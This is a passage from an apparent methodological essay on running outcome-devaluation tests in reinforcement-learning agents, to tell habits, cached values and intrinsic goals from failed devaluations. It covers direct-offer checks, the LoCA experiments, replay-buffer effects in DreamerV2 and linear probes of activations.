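Longer training only let more inattentive people stay in the sample, but after the exclusions it seems to have made people more habitual. This worry is plausible because Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspect that their participants with more training were less confused by the announcement.

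Excluding people for what they do in the test itself is even worse. De Wit and colleagues suspected that 6 of the 43 people in their experiment with points had misunderstood the instructions, because they responded more for devalued outcomes than for valued ones or did not respond for valued ones at all. But a person with a strong habit could also respond a good deal for devalued outcomes, so a rule like this can remove some of the behaviour the experiment is meant to detect. The researchers sensibly kept all 43 in the main analysis, repeated it without the six, and reported that the result was the same.

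Researchers should base the main comparison on everyone assigned to a group and report how many in each group failed the check. An analysis of only those who passed can come second, with a pass mark fixed beforehand. Gillan and colleagues instead kept every participant and added the check score to the analysis as a graded measure. This uses more information than a pass mark does, but it doesn't remove the bias, because people with equal scores after different training may still differ in other ways.

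The failures could also affect the comparison between groups, even if the excluded people reveal nothing about habit because the devaluation never took effect in them. In the invented example, 40 people failed the check after one day of training and 10 after three. If the devaluation had worked on all of them, between 48 and 88 people would have adjusted in the one-day group and between 57 and 67 in the three-day group. These ranges overlap, so the difference between 80% and 63% does not establish an effect of training.

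The best solution is to prevent most failures. Experimenters who devalue a food by pairing it with illness often continue until every animal refuses it. With people, researchers can repeat the announcement of the outcome's new value until each participant can state it, though this only ensures that they have taken in the information.

### Reporting the check for each training run

A training run is the artificial agent's counterpart of a participant. Two agents trained with the same program can end up behaving differently, because training starts from random values and involves random events. If a researcher trains 20 agents in the mazes, devalues the chests for all of them and reports only averages, the result will be as ambiguous as Pool's.

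Suppose 12 of the 20 agents refuse worthless chests after the devaluation and 8 collect fewer keys. Both of these tables fit those counts.

| First possibility | Fewer keys | As many keys |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses chests | 8 | 4 |
| Still opens chests | 0 | 8 |

| Second possibility | Fewer keys | As many keys |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses chests | 4 | 8 |
| Still opens chests | 4 | 4 |

In the first case, most of the agents that go on collecting keys still open chests, so they may collect keys because they still value chests. Only four agents have given up chests and kept collecting keys, which makes them candidates for having a habit or an intrinsic goal. In the second case, there are eight such candidates. Another four agents collect fewer keys while still opening chests, which suggests that the devaluation phase disrupted their behaviour in some way unrelated to the value of chests. Readers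 can tell these cases apart only if researchers publish both results for every run, preferably as graded scores rather than passes and failures.

Experiments on software agents can also avoid the weaknesses of the human correlations. An experimenter can measure an agent's refusal rate almost without noise by offering chests to many copies of it. The experimenter can also vary the strength of the devaluation by letting some copies open ten worthless chests, others a hundred and others a thousand, while control copies open the same number of chests that still give a reward. Within a single run, all the copies start out identical, so differences in attentiveness or skill cannot explain why copies with more devaluation refuse more chests or collect fewer keys.

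If such an agent collects fewer keys as its refusals rise, it was collecting keys at least partly for the chests. If its refusals rise from none to nearly all while its key collecting stays level with the control copies', a weak devaluation no longer plausibly explains the null result in that run. Runs in which refusals never rise should stay in the report, marked as failed devaluations.

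## Which kinds of agent can respond to a changed outcome at all?

For some artificial agents, experience with worthless chests cannot change how many keys they collect, because nothing they learn about chests can affect the choice to pick up a key. Unlike with a rat, the experimenter can often learn this by examining the program before running the test.

*Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) compared learning algorithms in simulated mazes where a reward or a passage changed after training. Some algorithms could choose correctly immediately after the change, while others first had to travel the route again. The researchers found no parameter settings that removed this need, although poor settings could make a capable algorithm fail.

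If the experiment's design gives the devaluation no way to affect the agent's choice, a null result is certain in advance, and the experimenter learns nothing new from it. How devaluation can affect choice depends on the kind of agent.

| Agent | How the change can reach the choice of keys | When a null result is certain |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy | Through something the agent observes | The agent's observations are the same whatever chests are worth |
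| Learner with cached values | Through trips from a key to a worthless chest, real or replayed | The agent meets worthless chests only on their own |
| Planner with a learned reward model | Through a new estimate of what chests pay | The reward model is fixed |
| Agent with its goal as an input | Through a different goal input | The goal input stays the same |
| Recurrent agent that learns within an episode | Through rewards it observes earlier in the episode | A new episode begins before the test |

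### Fixed policies

A policy is the rule that turns an agent's observations into actions. In a neural network, it depends on the weights, the numbers adjusted in training. Schulz and Scheuber point out that a language model's reply depends only on its weights, its input and a random draw, unless someone intervenes inside the model. The same is true of a maze agent that has no memory and has stopped learning. Suppose this agent sees only the maze, not its reward. If the experimenter edits the game so that chests give no reward, the agent's action probabilities stay exactly the same. Even a perfectly goal-directed agent would keep collecting keys, because it has no sign that anything has changed.

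One remedy is to let the weights change while the agent opens worthless chests, then freeze them again before the test. But the same weights help process both chests and keys, so this training may reduce key collecting even if the agent doesn't anticipate that the chests will be worthless. Experimenters can measure how much of the drop comes from retraining in general by giving a control copy the same amount of training while a different object loses its value.

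The experimenter can also record observations from the test maze, feed them to the devalued and control copies, and compare the action probabilities. If these are identical to the last digit, more test runs are pointless.

### Cached values

Russek and colleagues give the standard rule for updating a cached value, known as temporal-difference learning:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[R + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here V(s) is the stored value of a situation, s′ is the next situation, and R is the reward received between the two. The learning rate α sets how far each experience moves the value, and the discount γ makes later rewards count for less.

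The rule changes only the value of the situation the agent has just left, so opening worthless chests on their own lowers the value of a chest but not of a key. If the agent has made no trips from a key to a chest since the devaluation, a null result in extinction only confirms what the experimenter could have predicted from the code.

Many learners store past steps and train on them again later, and this replay can let them respond to a changed outcome. If the agent replays an old step from a key to a chest after the chest has lost its value, the key loses value too. Russek and colleagues note that with enough replay, such a learner can match a planner. However, the store may also contain old chest openings with their original reward, and replaying those could restore the chest's former value. Experimenters therefore have to control what is in the store and report how much replay took place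 before the test.

An agent can also respond to devaluation without planning step by step. An agent that uses a successor representation stores how often it expects to visit each later situation separately from the reward in each situation. *Reward Bases* explains that such an agent can recompute its values instantly when a reward changes. But in Russek and colleagues' simulations, the basic version of this agent failed to take a detour after learning that a passage was blocked, because its expected visits were out of date. So an agent that collects fewer keys after devaluation may still keep collecting them after it learns, at a chest, that keys no longer open chests.

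### Planners

A planner (an agent that uses tree search) evaluates the consequences it predicts using a reward model, its learned estimate of the reward in each situation. The devaluation has to lower this estimate for chests, which cannot happen if the developer froze the reward model along with the rest of the agent.

An agent that plans must also plan far enough ahead to reach the outcome whose value has changed. The agent in *A single reinforcement learning model to unify habit formation and Pavlovian-instrumental interaction* plans a few steps ahead and uses a cached value for everything beyond. Its search is just deep enough to include going to the lever, going to the food tray and eating. If the search were shallower, the cached value would cover eating, and a change in the food's value would not immediately affect lever pressing.

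Even with this depth, the effect of devaluation shrank with longer training, including when learning was turned off during the test. The paper attributes this to the cached part, which takes longer to learn and gradually gains influence. A null result in such an agent is informative because the design allows either result.

### Goals as inputs

Some agents receive a goal, such as a sentence or a picture, along with their observations. The experimenter can devalue chests by replacing the goal of opening them with another goal. If the goal input stays the same and the agent has stopped learning, it will collect as many keys as before.

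However, changing an agent's goal input does not always change its action. *EVOKE* (2026) tested agents on 812 pairs of goals in games they had not seen. Within each pair, the situation, the history and the available actions were the same, but no action that helped with one goal helped with the other. An agent solved a pair if it ranked a helpful action first under both goals. The starting agent solved 19.5% of the pairs, compared with 0.3% for random choice. More than half of its errors were actions that would have helped with the other goal, which the paper calls habitual errors. Training with alternative goals more than doubled the share of pairs solved. Since training can make this kind of agent respond to a changed goal, a null result is worth explaining.

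A drop in the action is weaker evidence of foresight here than in a rat. During training, the agent may have learned to pick up keys when its goal was "open chests" and to ignore them when its goal was "reach the exit". Changing the goal would then only switch the agent from one learned response to another. A better test uses a goal that the agent has never had in a maze with keys.

### Learning within an episode

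A recurrent network carries information from one step to the next in its internal activity. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) describes an agent with such a network, which chooses actions based on all its observations, actions and rewards so far in the current episode. Its weights are fixed after training, but it can keep learning from rewards because its activity still changes.

The internal activity resets at the start of each episode, so if the agent opens worthless chests in one episode and is tested in the next, it has no trace of the devaluation. The devaluation and the test must therefore happen in the same episode. How long the agent can retain the devaluation depends on the design. The network in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* keeps its weights fixed for a session of 500 trials and adjusts to rewards within the session through its activity alone. The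 agent in *METTA* (2026) also receives its previous action and reward as inputs, and its within-episode memory resets each episode, but the framework has a separate way of combining information across episodes. In a language model, the text of the conversation plays a similar role, and starting a new conversation removes it.

A recurrent agent can still learn during an extinction test when its weights are fixed, because each time it picks up a key and gets no reward, that experience becomes part of the history it acts on. The control copy has the same experience, so the comparison remains fair, but the effect of the devaluation may soon be hard to see. The experimenter can avoid this by saving the agent's internal state at the end of the devaluation phase, starting many test runs from it, and counting only the first choice in each.

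### The key and the chest in numbers

Suppose an agent stands next to a key. Taking the key leads to a chest worth 1, while leaving gives a reward of 0.2. With a discount of 0.9, taking the key is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the agent takes it. The chest then becomes worth −1. The agent learns this only at the chest, where it can now walk away for a reward of 0.

A planner calculates that its best option at the chest will be to walk away. Taking the key is now worth 0.9 × 0 = 0, less than the 0.2 for leaving, so it leaves.

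A cached-value learner has also learned that opening the chest is worth −1, but its stored value for taking the key is still 0.9. It takes the key, reaches the chest and does not open it.

Suppose a planner also places a fixed intrinsic value of 0.5 on having a key. Taking the key is then worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.5, which is more than 0.2, so this planner too takes the key and then refuses the chest.

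| Agent | Value of taking the key, before → after | Takes the key afterwards | Opens a chest in front of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.9 → 0 | No | No |
| Cached-value learner | 0.9 → 0.9 | Yes | No |
| Planner with an intrinsic value on keys | 1.4 → 0.5 | Yes | No |
| Planner that did not register the change | 0.9 → 0.9 | Yes | Yes |

A direct-offer test identifies the planner that did not register the change, because only that agent opens the chest. But it does not distinguish the cached-value learner from the planner that values keys for their own sake, since both take the key and refuse the chest.

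### Separating a cached value from an intrinsic goal

One way to tell a cached value from a fixed intrinsic value is to let the agent keep taking keys and reaching the worthless chest. Walking away gives a reward of 0, so each trip moves the cached value toward 0. With a learning rate of 0.5, it falls from 0.9 to 0.45, then 0.225, then 0.1125. The agent stops taking the key after the third trip because the value is now below 0.2. The fixed intrinsic value stays at 0.5, so an agent with that value continues.

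The number of trips needed depends on the learning rate. At a rate of 0.05 the cached-value learner needs 30 trips, and at 0.01 it needs 150. An experimenter who stopped after 20 trips could easily mistake a slow learner for an agent with an intrinsic goal.

In neural networks, old values can also outlast the training that produced them. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that agents trained on one goal and then another still valued features of the first goal, even when those features had no part in the second. Training that only stops rewarding something may give an agent little reason to stop valuing it. The experimenter should therefore ensure that the agent keeps taking useless keys and loses reward by doing so, as it does here by giving up the 0.2. But an intrinsic goal in a real network may not be fixed, and enough experience of losing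 reward by pursuing it could remove it too.

Another way is to vary the reward for leaving, with learning switched off. This requires an agent that has already learned the reward for each exit in training. The cached-value learner takes the key whenever the reward for leaving is below 0.9, both before and after the devaluation. For the planner with the intrinsic value, this threshold falls from 1.4 to 0.5. If the reward for leaving is 0.2, both agents take the key and the test shows no difference from the controls. If it is 0.7, the cached-value learner still takes the key, but the planner with the intrinsic value leaves, while its control copy takes the key.

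This method is weaker when the agent combines planning with caching. An agent that equally weights a planned value of 0 and a cached value of 0.9 has a limit of 0.45, similar to that of the planner with the intrinsic value. Further trips to the worthless chest would distinguish the two, because the mixed agent's limit would keep falling toward 0.

### A simulated devaluation in a neural agent

*Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes* (Han, Doya and colleagues, 2024) reports a devaluation experiment on a simulated robot that sees a T-shaped maze through a camera. In training, the reward was 1,000 at the left exit and 500 at the right. The left exit's reward dropped to zero after 40,000, 80,000, 160,000 or 320,000 training steps. For each length of training, the researchers ran 50 agents with different random starting values.

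Each agent's movements depend on an internal variable called its intention, which it estimates in two ways. The habitual estimate uses only what the agent has seen. The goal-directed estimate comes from searching for an intention whose predicted future view matches a picture of the agent's goal. The agent then averages the two, weighting each by its precision (one divided by its variance). If the habitual estimate has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the goal-directed one has 1, the weights are 4 and 1, so habit contributes 80%. Han and colleagues call this share the habitual ratio.

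To devalue the left exit, the researchers replaced the goal picture with the view from the right exit and updated the agent's remembered reward for the left one. They recorded which exit each agent used in its first two trials. Agents trained for 40,000 or 80,000 steps shifted significantly toward the right exit. The shift was less clear in agents trained for 160,000 or 320,000 steps, which also had a higher habitual ratio.

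The researchers report no separate test of whether the agents still valued the left exit, but a failure to deliver or register the change is unlikely to explain the result, because they changed the goal and the remembered reward directly. An offer test, such as placing the agent right next to the left exit, could also be misleading, since the habitual estimate might lead it to take that exit even if the agent no longer valued it.

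The procedure differs from an animal devaluation in two other ways. The new picture removed the old destination but also gave the agent a different one, so a shift to the right shows that the agent can follow a new goal. The test was also not an extinction test, because the exits still gave their current rewards and the network still updated every five steps, so the agent could have learned a little during the two trials. The best evidence for habit in this experiment is therefore the habitual ratio, which the researchers could calculate from the agent's internal variables.

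The agents with more training also took longer to settle on the right exit, but habit does not fully explain this. After the change, their habitual estimates became more uncertain than those of agents with less training, so the agents with more training relied more on the goal-directed estimate, which also needed time to adapt. A slow change in behaviour is therefore a poor measure of habit, even in an agent with a separate habit component.

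Later work has extended these ideas beyond simple mazes. *Habitizing Diffusion Planning for Efficient and Effective Decision Making* (2025) builds on Han and colleagues' framework and notes that they had not compared it with leading machine learning methods. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) simulates everyday human behaviour in realistic 3D environments.

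A null result in a simulation may be the result the model was built to produce. In *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, an agent changed its behaviour immediately after devaluation if it had 40 training trials, but not if it had 240. According to *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals*, researchers treat reproducing this pattern as a key validation of such models. A successful simulation shows that a proposed mechanism is enough to produce the pattern found in animals, but it is much weaker evidence about how an agent that wasn't designed to form habits will behave.

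## Does the agent refuse the outcome when it is offered directly?

Experimenters can check whether a devaluation worked in an artificial agent much as they do in a rat, by offering the outcome and seeing whether the agent takes it. The outcome is one step away, so the agent can refuse it without planning ahead or knowing how to obtain it. If the agent refuses chests but still collects the keys that open them, it isn't collecting them because it failed to register the devaluation.

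### How to make the offer

In the maze, the experimenter places the agent between a chest and a neutral alternative, such as a tile that gives a very small reward, each one step away. The experimenter repeats the offer many times, swapping the sides, and records how often the agent opens the chest, takes the alternative or does neither. The agent gets these offers before and after the devaluation, and so does an untreated copy that has spent the same number of steps with chests that still give a reward.

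The alternative tile has to be worth slightly more than the devalued chest. If both are worth nothing, an agent that has fully learned the chest's new value has no reason to prefer either, and may open the chest half the time. The agent should also know the tile from training, since it might otherwise avoid the tile because it is unfamiliar.

These invented results show what each measurement adds.

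| Opens chest, before → after | Takes alternative, after | Untreated copy opens chest | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% → 3% | 95% | 96% | The chest has lost its value |
| 97% → 94% | 5% | 96% | The agent still values the chest or opens it by reflex |
| 50% → 48% | 50% | 51% | The agent never preferred chests |
| 97% → 4% | 6% | 96% | The agent has become inactive |
| 97% → 5% | 93% | 8% | Further training changed the choice, whatever chests were worth |

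Without the alternative, an agent in a dead end might open the chest because it can do nothing else. The alternative also helps identify an inactive agent, which chooses neither. The offers before the devaluation show whether the agent was indifferent from the start. The untreated copy covers the case in the last row, where the copy stopped opening the chest even though the chest had kept its value for it.

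Schulz and Scheuber list two explanations of this last kind that apply whenever an experimenter trains an agent further. The training may have damaged the agent in general, or the procedure may have had side effects, such as forgetting. They recommend testing unrelated abilities and putting a control copy through the same training steps without the feature under study. In the maze, the experimenter can also offer a second kind of object that has kept its value, because an agent that now refuses everything has not learned anything specific about chests.

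Refusing the chest is stronger evidence than accepting it, because opening a chest is a trained action that an agent may perform by reflex when a chest is in front of it. To test for this, the experimenter can raise the reward for the alternative in steps, much as in the earlier test that varied the reward for leaving a key. An agent that still values the chest should switch once the alternative is worth more, while an agent acting by reflex should keep opening the chest.

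### Separate copies for the check and the test

The experimenter can keep the check from affecting the main test by running the two on separate copies of the devalued agent, and can do the same with the untreated agent. The devalued copies start out identical, so if those given the check refuse the chest, the others would also have refused it at the start of the main test.

If an agent has stopped learning and has no memory, an offer leaves no trace and a single copy could take both tests.

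A copy must include everything that affects the test, including the current internal state if the agent has a memory. If the test involves learning, Schulz and Scheuber add that the copies must share the training procedure's running statistics and stored experience. Otherwise, two agents with identical weights may learn differently from the same events.

In the main comparison in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026) started every condition within a run from the same saved agent, so differences in earlier training could not explain differences between conditions. They repeated the comparison with five training runs. Training two agents from the same random seed (the number that determines a program's random choices) is not a safe substitute, because Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the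 Actor Forgets*, found that the same seed could produce qualitatively different runs.

### A reward that changes in one place

Machine learning researchers have run a closely related experiment since 2020, although they did not set out to study habits or intrinsic goals. Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, wanted to measure whether an agent can use new information about one place to change its behaviour everywhere else. LoCA stands for local change adaptation. The environment has two goals, T1 and T2, far apart, and the experiment has three phases:

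- In phase 1, the agent trains in the whole environment. T1 gives a reward of 4 and T2 a reward of 2.
- In phase 2, T1 gives only 1. The agent trains in a small zone around T1, which it cannot leave.
- In phase 3, the agent trains in the whole environment again, with the reward at T1 still 1.

Phase 2 devalues T1, which keeps some value, but the drop reverses the best choice almost everywhere in the 25-by-4 grid. Each step reduces the value of a later reward by 3%, so 23 steps roughly halve it. The agent should therefore go to T1 in phase 1 and T2 in phase 2, unless the other is at least 23 steps closer.

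To test the agent, the researchers pause learning, place it roughly midway between the goals and see whether it reaches T2 within a set time. Pausing the learning serves the same purpose as withholding food in an extinction test. They begin these tests at the start of phase 3 and repeat them as training continues. The LoCA regret adds up the failures:

regret = Σ (1 − fᵢ) × Δ

Here fᵢ is the share of trials in test i that end at T2, and Δ is the number of training steps between tests. If Δ is 500 and an agent fails every trial in the first test, half in the second and none after that, its regret is 500 + 250 = 750. An agent that switches to T2 before phase 3 training begins has a regret of 0.

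A planner that recalculated the value of every square had a regret of 0, even with a tenth of the usual learning rate. Sarsa, a standard method that learns cached values, had a regret of about 14,900. The researchers also tested MuZero, which combines neural networks with tree search. In a task where an underpowered car has to climb a hill, its lowest regret was about 2,200, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa. MuZero adapted faster than Sarsa but still needed retraining, which a planner with an accurate model would not need.

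The experiment does not include a direct offer. An agent in the zone around T1 cannot leave, and a reward of 1 is better than nothing, so it should go to T1 whether or not it has registered the drop in reward. Its behaviour near T1 therefore does not show how much it values T1. A direct offer would place the agent one step from both goals, but the goals are fixed and far apart. To find out why agents failed, researchers have mostly examined how the agents work and what rewards they predict.

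### Agents that registered the change but did not use it

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues simplified the experiment in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022). They count an agent as adaptive if, after enough training, it earns close to the maximum in both phase 1 and phase 2, wherever in the environment the test starts. They began with three simple agents that store their model of the grid in tables.

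One agent predicted one step ahead and, after each move, updated the value of a randomly chosen square. Another also predicted one step ahead but updated only the value of the square it was on. The third predicted two steps ahead at once and updated the values of randomly chosen squares. All three did about equally well in phase 1, but only the first switched to T2 in phase 2.

The agent that updated only the value of the square it occupied failed to use the new reward information. It had the same kind of model as the successful agent, so it could register the new reward at T1. But it spent phase 2 inside the zone, so the values of all the squares outside did not change.

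The agent with two-step predictions also failed to use what it had learned, but for a different reason. It predicted outcomes as if, after the next action, it would carry on as it had in phase 1, when it was heading for T1. It could therefore learn that T1 had become worse but not work out where a new route would lead.

These failures were not null results, because in phase 2 both agents mostly moved back and forth without reaching either goal. Sarsa had a higher average score because it kept going to T1 and collecting the reward of 1 there. To test whether an agent still works for a devalued outcome, an experimenter should therefore count how often the agent reaches that outcome, since a low score may mean that it has given up the old goal without finding the new one.

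Wan and colleagues think a similar problem explains part of MuZero's failure. MuZero searches a few steps ahead and relies on learned values beyond that. It trains those values on targets that it calculated and stored when it visited each place. During phase 2 it makes no new visits outside the zone, so the targets there still reflect the old reward. On this account, MuZero also failed to use what it had learned about the new reward. Wan and colleagues based this explanation on an analysis of the algorithm, not on measurements of what MuZero predicted at T1.

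Van Seijen and colleagues had suspected that MuZero's predictions depended too much on its earlier behaviour. In their grid, an agent with two-step predictions had about 15 times the regret of one with one-step predictions. Either way, the fault is in how the agent uses the new reward to make its choice.

### Agents that never registered the change

Wan and colleagues then tested two agents that learn from images, PlaNet and DreamerV2. Both have a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen next and what reward will follow. PlaNet searches for a good plan before it acts. DreamerV2 uses experience simulated by its world model to train an actor, the part that chooses its actions. The agents controlled a jointed arm and earned reward for keeping its tip on one of two targets, which served as T1 and T2. Neither agent adapted in phase 2.

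This time the researchers could see what the world model predicted. At the end of phase 2, DreamerV2 still overestimated the reward at T1, so it had failed to register the change in reward. The cause was its replay buffer, the store of past steps on which it trains, which still held many steps from phase 1, when T1 gave 4. DreamerV2 kept learning from these steps alongside the new ones. PlaNet's predictions were similar.

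*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) later reported that DreamerV2 with a large buffer predicted a reward of about 2.5 for T1. T2 gave 2, so an agent that estimated T2 accurately would be right to prefer T1 given these predictions, and its preference would not be evidence of habit. If the model predicts the average of the rewards it trains on, a prediction of 2.5 means that half the examples from T1 are out of date. The prediction would fall below 2 only if fewer than a third of the examples were out of date.

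The obvious remedy is to empty the buffer when the reward changes. When Wan and colleagues did this, DreamerV2 predicted the reward at T1 correctly, but its predictions for the rest of the environment became badly wrong, and it still did not adapt. Training without examples from outside the zone had overwritten what the network had learned there, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The agent had registered the devaluation but no longer had an accurate value for the better option. An experimenter can detect this by also offering the outcome that has kept its value. If the agent no longer takes that outcome, its failure to switch is little evidence of habit.

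### Repairing the memory

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues changed which stored steps the agent discards. An ordinary buffer deletes its oldest step when it is full. Once a neighbourhood holds enough steps, their buffer deletes the oldest step in it each time a new one is added there. They defined neighbourhoods with a network trained early on to give similar codes to situations one action apart. New experience at T1 therefore replaces old experience at T1, and the experience stored from T2 is kept.

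With this buffer, DreamerV2 and PlaNet came close to the maximum in phase 2, and DreamerV2 predicted a reward of about 1 at T1. This is the best evidence that the agents originally failed because they had not registered the new value. The researchers had mainly changed the data the world model learned from, and both agents then chose well, so their planning and policy learning could already handle the new value once the world model had learned it.

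In a small grid world, agents with the largest ordinary replay buffers also chose almost optimally for a while during phase 2, when they had enough new examples from T1 and had not yet lost their old examples from elsewhere. Later they got worse again. An agent's response to a direct offer at one point in training is therefore weak evidence about the agent at another point, so the copies of the agent used for the check and the main test should come from the same checkpoint.

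In *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024) instead divided the world model, with a separate reward predictor for each of several regions. When the agent encounters an unexpected reward, it clears the old data for that region and retrains only that region's predictor. PlaNet and Dreamer adapted faster with this design than with the local-forgetting buffer, including when rewards were noisy and when movement near T1 became slippery in phase 2.

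Both remedies suit this experiment particularly well because the reward changes in one small region, exploration is easy, and a target in the arm task is only about 25 actions away. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues caution that larger tasks may also need better planning. An agent that registers a change in their experiments could still fail to use it in a task where the outcome is further away.

### World models from 2025 and 2026

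The same choice about old data arises in more recent agents. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) reports that small replay buffers made forgetting high and unstable in a simpler reinforcement learner, and that intermediate sizes worked best.

Yang and colleagues tested DreamerV3 on a simulated walking robot whose motors lost half their strength. This changes the effects of actions rather than the value of outcomes, so it is not a devaluation. Old data can still interfere in the same way.

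| Motor strength | Return with all past data | Return with the newest 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently halved | 177 | 323 |
| Alternating between full and half | 481 | 290 |
| Unchanged | 936 | 735 |

Discarding old data helped after a permanent change but did harm when the old conditions kept returning or when nothing had changed. An experimenter who empties the buffer to help a devaluation take effect should also empty the untreated copy's buffer, because losing data may by itself make the agent collect fewer keys. *Adaptive Memory for Online Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Model Changes* (2026) describes a more selective method, which decides separately for each reward and each transition how much old data to use.

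Nijjer found the opposite fault in DreamerV3, where the world model still held information that the actor no longer acted on. Three agents learned four small grid-world tasks in sequence and kept all their past experience. By the end, their reward predictions for the second task still separated success from failure as well as they had just after training on it, but their average returns on that task had fallen to 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25, below the pass mark of 0.6.

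In Nijjer's experiment, the agents stopped obtaining an outcome that had kept its value, whereas the concern after a devaluation is that an agent will keep working for a worthless one. Prediction and action could differ in either direction. For example, a world model may correctly predict no reward from a chest while the actor still opens it. A direct offer would reveal this error, which can't be detected from the reward prediction alone. The experiment tested only three agents in small tasks, so it shows that prediction and action can differ but not how often they do.

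In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) conclude from the LoCA results that an agent that learns a model and plans with it may still be unable to correct one part of the model and keep the rest. A wrong action, they write, may come from a failure to retrieve information, predict consequences, compare them or construct a plan, and they recommend testing each of these separately. Offering the outcome directly partly separates them, because it removes most of the need for planning.

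### Letting the agent learn again

To run the equivalent of a reacquisition test, the experimenter resumes training with the devalued outcome. The agent returns to mazes where it can reach both keys and worthless chests, with learning on, and the experimenter measures how quickly the number of keys it collects falls.

With rats, the food stays the same and only the animal's liking for it changes, so a rat without the aversion has no reason to stop pressing. With an artificial agent, the experimenter has set the reward to zero, so almost any agent that learns from reward will eventually stop collecting keys, even if the earlier devaluation had no effect on it. The decline is therefore informative only in comparison with an untreated copy meeting unrewarded chests for the first time. If the devaluation worked, the devalued copy should stop collecting sooner. Another copy should continue with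 chests that still give reward, to show whether collecting would have fallen anyway.

As a rough guide, with the rewards from the earlier example of keys and chests and a learning rate of 0.05, these agents stop taking keys after the following number of trips.

| Agent | Devalued copy | Untreated copy |
|---|---|---|
| Planner that registered the change | 0 | 10 |
| Planner that did not register the change | 10 | 10 |
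| Cached-value learner that registered the change | 30 | 37 |
| Planner with a fixed intrinsic value of 0.5 on keys | Never stops | Never stops |

A decline clearly faster than the untreated copy's shows that the devaluation had registered, while equal declines suggest that it had not. But the cached-value learner's head start is only 7 trips in 37, which an experimenter could easily miss in noisy data, so a direct offer is a much more sensitive check for this kind of agent.

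If both copies decline slowly, the agent may rely on cached values, or it may be a slow learner with a lot of old data. The time needed to adapt also depends on the size of the change. In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026), a model car needed about 10,000 steps to adapt to one change in its handling and about 40,000 to adapt from simulation to the real car, so no fixed number of steps separates fast from slow. Wan and colleagues also criticise the LoCA regret on this point, because good exploration or a good representation of the environment can speed up retraining even in an agent that does not plan.

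If neither copy declines, keys may have become an intrinsic goal, but there are more ordinary explanations. Wan and colleagues point out that an agent may be unable to learn the changed task under any conditions. The experimenter can test for this by training a new agent with worthless chests from the start. Wan and colleagues also note that an agent's learning or exploration rates may shrink over time, which suits an environment that never changes. To test for this, the experimenter can check whether a copy of the old agent learns an unrelated new reward.

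With its old data still in the buffer, DreamerV2 kept going to the worse target, T1, in phase 3, even when Wan and colleagues extended the training. Its world model still overestimated the reward there, so the agent had never fully learned that T1 had been devalued. Someone looking only at its behaviour might have concluded that T1 had become an end in itself.

Retraining also changes the agent, since trips to worthless chests can weaken the cached value or intrinsic goal that the experimenter wants to identify. It can also harm other abilities. When Nijjer retrained one agent on imagined experience to recover a lost skill, its return on that task fell to zero and its return on another task fell to 0.08. Experimenters should therefore retrain a copy and keep the original for later tests.

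## Does the agent represent the outcome as devalued?

A direct offer shows what an agent does with a chest, but the agent may open it by reflex or refuse it for reasons unrelated to its worth. If the agent is a neural network, the experimenter can also check whether its activations, the numbers it computes between observation and action, contain information about what a chest is worth. The experimenter can do this during the extinction test, while the agent stands next to a key and no chest is within reach. A direct offer can't show whether the new value is available at that point.

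### How a probe works

A probe is a simple model trained to read a given piece of information from an agent's activations, without changing the agent. The experimenter runs the agent through many situations, records the activations, and labels each recording with the fact of interest, such as whether the maze contains a chest. The experimenter then trains the probe to predict the labels from some of the recordings and tests it on the rest.

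Most probes are linear. For each possible answer k, a linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. This gives a score w_k · g, where g is the list of activations and w_k is the list of weights for that answer. The probe predicts the answer with the highest score.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on the activations of an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. For each square of the board, a probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. They trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 episodes from other levels. Probes trained on the board itself did far worse. The agent had therefore computed something about its future moves that a simple model could not easily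 read off the board.

### Presence, reward and value

A probe might distinguish a devalued agent's activations from an untreated copy's with 95% accuracy. This alone would not show that the agent values chests less, because the two copies were trained differently and may differ in many ways. The conclusions a probe can support depend on how the experimenter labels the recordings.

| What the probe predicts | Labels for its training | What success would show |
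|---|---|---|
| A chest is present | Mazes with and without a chest | The agent distinguishes chests from other things |
| The chest's reward has changed | Chests that still pay and chests that no longer do | Information about the change has reached the agent |
| The agent values the chest less | How much reward the agent gives up to reach an object | The devaluation has registered |

A recurrent agent's activations might retain information about the last reward it received. A probe could then decode from them that the last chest gave no reward, even if the agent still values chests as much as before.

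The reward an experimenter assigns to an object is also a poor measure of how much the agent values it. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* found that agents valued an object's shape much less if they had first learned to pursue a different object than if they had trained only on that one. A probe trained on the assigned rewards would miss this difference. It is better to base the probe's labels on the agent's choices, for example by measuring how large an alternative reward has to be before the agent gives up the object.

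The experimenter should train such a probe before the devaluation, on objects of different worth, and apply it unchanged afterwards. If the reading falls for chests and stays the same for other objects, the agent probably values chests less. If the reading shifts for all objects, the extra training has probably altered the activations so much that the probe no longer fits. The worth of the same object should also vary across the training examples, because otherwise the probe may only learn to recognise chests. The maze makes this easy, since a locked chest is worth more to an agent holding a key.

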